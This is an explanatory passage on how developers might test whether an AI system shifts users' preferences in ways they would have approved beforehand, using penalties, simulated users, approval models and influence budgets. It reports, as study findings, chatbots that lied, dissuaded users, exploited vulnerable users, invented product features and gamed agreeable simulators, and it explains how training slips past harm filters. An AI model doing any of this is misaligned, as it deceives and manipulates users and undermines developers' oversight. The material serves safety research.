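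In Britain, the British Board of Film Classification decides a film's certificate independently of the studio that made it. An outside body with no stake in the answers could likewise write, or at least approve, the questions about preference change and run the reflective conversations. It could also test each question by asking some users whether they want the change and others whether they want to avoid it. If the results depended heavily on which question people got, the company would have little reason to treat a yes as approval.

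An outside body would still need the company's data to know what to warn people about, and it could handle only a limited number of questions. It would be most useful for large changes that many users face, such as growing attachment to an AI companion. For smaller changes, and those a system learns to cause before it has users, a developer would have to guess what people would have said.

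## Predicting approval while an AI system is being trained

While Ruth's assistant is still being trained, the company can't ask her to approve of a change, because nobody knows yet what the change will be. The company could test each candidate policy on people and see how their preferences change, but a taste for solitude takes months to develop. If training compared 1,000 policies, and 100 people tried each one for six months, the company would need 100,000 people. Training also works in rounds, each building on the last, so twenty rounds would take ten years.

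Such an experiment would also change its participants, and the test requires them to approve such changes first. Volunteers can agree to a trial of a finished assistant, as patients do with a new treatment. Exposing them to hundreds of untested policies, some of them harmful, is much harder to justify. Carroll and colleagues give the cost and the risk of side effects as reasons not to collect data by running unsafe recommenders on real users. Williams and colleagues, whose chatbots learned to encourage drug use, used simulated users because of cost and ethics. A developer who wants to apply the prior endorsement test during training therefore has to predict people's approval.

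### A procedure in four steps

The following procedure is hypothetical, although researchers have tried some of its parts. For each candidate policy and each user, the developer would:

1. predict how the user's preferences would develop under the policy;
2. describe that shift, and the methods behind it, to a model of the user as she was beforehand;
3. estimate from the model's answers how likely she would be to approve;
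4. reject the policy if that probability is too low, or take points off its score.

Suppose one policy would fill Ruth's year with novels and reduce her evenings with friends from four a week to one. The model of Ruth as she was in January predicts a 10% chance that she would approve. Another policy would leave her with three evenings a week with friends, and the predicted chance of approval is 90%. The developer's threshold is 80%, so it rejects the first policy and keeps the second.

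Subtracting points from a policy's score for likely refusal is riskier than rejecting the policy outright. Suppose the first policy scores 100 for engagement and the second 80, and Ruth has a 90% chance of refusing the first and a 10% chance of refusing the second. If the developer subtracts up to 20 points in proportion to the chance of refusal, the first policy scores 82 and the second 78, so training favours the one Ruth would almost certainly refuse. A maximum penalty of 50 points would reverse the order, at 55 to 75, but a still more engaging policy could outweigh that too. A threshold prevents high engagement from making up for likely refusal, though training may then settle on policies that only just pass.

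### Forecasting preferences with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues demonstrated the first step in 2022. They trained a model on records of the lists that users saw and the items they picked. The model estimates a user's current preferences from her history, then uses an assumed rule about how people choose to predict her next pick. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers had the model simulate her next pick, add it to her history, and repeat.

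The users were simulated too, because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences to check the estimates. They followed a version of Bernheim and colleagues' model, in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient to hold. The data consisted of 10,000 records of ten steps each. The estimates were almost as good as those from a calculation that was given the rule by which the preferences changed.

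The researchers then changed what the recommender was trained to maximise. They added two scores to ordinary engagement, and both act as penalties for changing people. One measures how engaging the user's picks would have been under her initial preferences. The other measures the same thing under the preferences she would have formed if the recommendations had been random, a rough substitute for having no recommender. The table gives average totals for recommenders that trained directly on the simulated users.

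| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences formed under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalties | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without penalties, the far-sighted recommender got the most engagement by moving users to preferences under which they enjoyed its content. That content had almost no value by their initial preferences, with a score of −0.08. The penalties raised this score to 6.21 and reduced engagement by about 30%.

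A real company would have to train its recommender inside the learned model, since it couldn't practise on its users. When the researchers did this, the penalised recommender reached a true total of 15.52 on the three scores combined, nearly as good as the 16.05 from training directly on the simulated users. The model still ranked the penalised recommender and the one without penalties correctly, but it was less reliable about the latter. It estimated a total of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, mostly because it underestimated how far that recommender would shift people's preferences from what they would otherwise have been.

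This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The recommenders could choose between only six kinds of list, so training had little chance to expose the model's mistakes, and real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways. The model also depends on the assumed rule about choice, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

### Closeness to old preferences is not approval

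The penalties measure how far people's preferences move, but someone can welcome a large change or object to a small one. The man who wants to like mushrooms would be delighted if a recommender taught him to. But every mushroom recipe scores badly by his initial tastes, so the first penalty would push the recommender back towards food he already enjoys. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static. Such a system would risk the lock-in described in their later work on changing reward functions. Conversely, a devout woman might accept new tastes in music, films and food but be horrified by a slight weakening of her faith, which might barely affect the videos she watches.

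The second penalty allows some change, because people's preferences also shift when recommendations are random. But nobody approved of those shifts either. A random feed could give someone a taste for gambling videos that she would have refused in advance, and the penalty would favour a recommender that produced the same taste.

The preferences in this model explain only what a user picks next. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't capture long-term preferences, and a user's wish to like mushrooms is even further removed from her choice between two recipes. So even with an accurate forecast of a user's preferences, the developer still needs to estimate separately whether she would approve of them.

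### How training finds the mistakes

Any model of approval will make mistakes, and training tends to find them. Suppose that training tries 100 policies that users would refuse, and that the approval model wrongly passes each one with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one passes is

> 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

or 99.4%. On average, five would pass. If changing people is the easiest way to raise engagement, those five may well outscore every acceptable policy, and training would then select one of them.

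Greater accuracy helps, but trying more policies can cancel the gain. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one of the 100 policies passes falls to about 10%, but if training tries 10,000 such policies, at least one is again almost certain to pass. Requiring two models to approve would cut the original 99.4% to about 22% if their errors were independent, but language models trained on similar text will often make the same mistakes.

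The policies in real training aren't independent either, since many are slight variations on one another. If the approval model gave all 100 the same verdict, the chance of a mistake would be only 5%. But once a policy has passed and scored well, the next round of training starts from it and tries similar ones, so a single mistaken approval can affect every later round.

Williams and colleagues saw this happen in experiments with a filter for harm, which is easier to build than a filter for disapproval. A second language model read the chatbot's conversations and vetoed harmful ones, so they didn't count as good examples in training. The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour but didn't eliminate it. With the vetoes, the chatbot that had lied about booking tickets stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter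 often failed to recognise this as harmful.

As another remedy, the researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training data, at one point making them three quarters of it. The chatbot that gave therapy-style advice remained almost as harmful, but the models scored better on tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked.

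Average predicted approval can hide cases like the chatbot that singled out the 2% of users who rewarded bad advice. Suppose the approval model correctly gives 98% of users a 95% chance of approving and the rest a 5% chance. The average is 93%, which passes a threshold of 80%, although one user in fifty would almost certainly refuse. The developer therefore has to apply the threshold to each user separately, and the approval model has to be accurate about unusual people as well as typical ones.

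### Showing people the consequences

People also approve of things because they don't know how those things will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with shopping chatbots in *RLHS*. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution and have to ask the chatbot which models have it. When the researchers trained a chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, it learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. Satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell.

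The researchers then delayed the rating. After each conversation, a larger language model simulated the customer's purchase and its outcome, such as the discovery that the television wasn't 8K. The model then took the customer's role and rated the chatbot. The researchers compared the two kinds of chatbot in a study with 200 people, who rated them on a five-point scale before and after learning whether the product met their requirements.

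| Chatbot trained on | Rating before learning the outcome | Rating after learning it | Rate of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so customers couldn't tell from the conversation which chatbot had misled them. Simulated consequences were enough to train a much more honest chatbot.

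This method models a later judgment, which is safe in a shop because the customer's preferences stay the same. She still wants 8K after the purchase, when she knows more. If a company simulated Ruth's year and then asked the simulated Ruth of December to rate the result, the company would be measuring later endorsement, and training would favour an assistant that made her like the result. To measure prior endorsement, the company would have to show the simulated year to a model of Ruth as she was in January. That would be better than asking about "quieter evenings", because the model would be responding to twelve months of consequences.

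Another difference between the shop and Ruth's life is harder to remove. The chatbot's claims about a television don't affect whether it has 8K resolution, but what Ruth's assistant says to her affects what she wants in December. Liang and colleagues can therefore keep the chatbot's claims out of their simulation of the world, so that the chatbot gains nothing by distorting it. A forecast of Ruth's preferences has to take her assistant's words into account, so training can lead the assistant to say things whose effects the forecast gets wrong.

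### How well language models imitate particular people

A language model could simulate Ruth as she was in January if the company gave it enough information about her. This would be a digital twin, like the one Villiger considered, but of her earlier self. Early results looked promising. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) describes a study in which AI agents based on long interviews matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

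Later tests have been less favourable. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of 1,784 Americans from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then compared the twins' responses with the people's own in 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to hiring algorithms. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.734 for a model given no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. A model given only 14 facts about the person, such as age, education and politics, did about as well as the full twin.

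Ahn and colleagues explain how a twin can seem accurate while revealing little about the individual. They split each answer into the average answer to the question and the person's deviation from it. If people on average rate a proposal at 60 out of 100 and one woman rates it at 75, her deviation is 15. Across four datasets, language models accounted for only 2% to 11% of the variation in these deviations. In all four, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model.

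Some deviation is inconsistency, which no model could predict. But in a group who answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, 61% of the variation was stable. Most of this stable variation was specific to particular questions, such as when someone is unusually keen on one proposal and unusually cool about another. The language model recovered about a tenth of it, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Longer descriptions of each person helped only a little, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1. Newer models may do better. A chatbot company mostly has its users' writing to work from, and *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models that inferred personality from such text made inferences close to what is typical of people in general.

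To test for prior endorsement, a model has to predict when a person's answer would differ from the majority's. Suppose 80% of people would approve of an assistant that made them more self-sufficient. A model that predicts approval for everyone is right 80% of the time, but it wrongly passes the policy for everyone who would have refused. None of these studies asked about changes to people's own preferences, so a model might do better on that question, but a developer has no reason to assume it would.

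The models also tend to predict answers that differ too little from person to person. In three of Ahn and colleagues' four data sets, predictions varied only about half to two thirds as much as people's real answers. Such a simulation is most likely to miss unusual people, including the few whom a chatbot could learn to exploit. Further training on human answers brought the variation closer to that of real answers in one data set, but made the model worse at predicting which person would give which answer.

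Simulated people may also approve too readily. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration, and gave more positive feedback than the people did. According to *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), an AI system can learn during training to exploit a simulator's tendency to agree, winning its approval without doing the task well.

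Developers can build better simulators. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes one that was trained on human conversations and 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. AI agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine unfamiliar simulators as the user. But those nine were also language models, and a simulator that convincingly imitates how customers talk may not accurately predict what they would approve of.

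Asking some real people is a more promising way to improve the predictions. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the same personal records, along with other people's answers to the question at hand. This model accounted for two to three times as much of the deviation as the language model did. A company could similarly describe a likely shift to a few thousand people, record who approves, and use their answers to predict Ruth's. But the statistical model still accounted for at most 15% of the variation, so predictions made this way would often be wrong about her.

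### An influence budget

When a developer can't predict approval reliably, it can limit how much the system changes people at all. Kanwal and Tran propose an "influence budget" for this purpose. The developer first chooses a baseline policy for comparison, which might be minimal intervention or, for an educational system, a human tutor. At each step t, the developer calculates

> D(t) = the distance between the preferences expected under the new policy and those expected under the baseline

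A policy is acceptable only if D(t) adds up to no more than a budget B over the whole period and never exceeds a limit d at any step. Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measure, the baseline and both limits for developers to choose.

Once a month, the developer could measure how many evenings a week Ruth would like to spend with friends. Suppose the baseline is four evenings, the yearly budget B is 3 and the monthly limit d is 0.5. A policy that reduced her wish to one evening would exceed the monthly limit immediately. A policy that reduced it to 3.75 evenings from the first month onwards would stay within the monthly limit and use exactly the full budget over the year, because 12 months at 0.25 each add up to 3.

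The budget doesn't require a model of approval, but it has to grow with the period it covers, or it will eventually rule out every lasting change. If the developer extended the period to two years, the same quarter of an evening would use 6 and exceed the budget, even though Ruth hadn't changed any further.

Kanwal and Tran intend the limit on each step to control how quickly people change. As written, it controls how far they are from the baseline, so Ruth's wish could drop by half an evening in the first month. To control speed as well, the developer could limit how much the distance grows each month.

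Expected preferences can also hide large changes. If a policy had an equal chance of making Ruth want two more evenings with friends or two fewer, her expected wish would still be four and the distance would be zero. If a developer applied the formula to all its users together, a policy that made 2% of them want three fewer evenings would lower the average by only 0.06. The limits therefore have to apply to each user and to each plausible way her preferences might develop.

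The developer still has to forecast preferences, and training can exploit errors in that forecast. But the developer can check a forecast of what people will want by asking early users after a few months. If nobody asked someone a question before her preferences changed, the developer has no similar way to check a guess about what she would have said.

Like Carroll and colleagues' penalties, the budget treats welcome and unwelcome changes alike. A budget low enough to protect Ruth from losing her friends would also stop an assistant from teaching a willing man to like mushrooms. A developer could therefore train the assistant with a small budget and allow a larger one for a particular change after release if the user asks for it.
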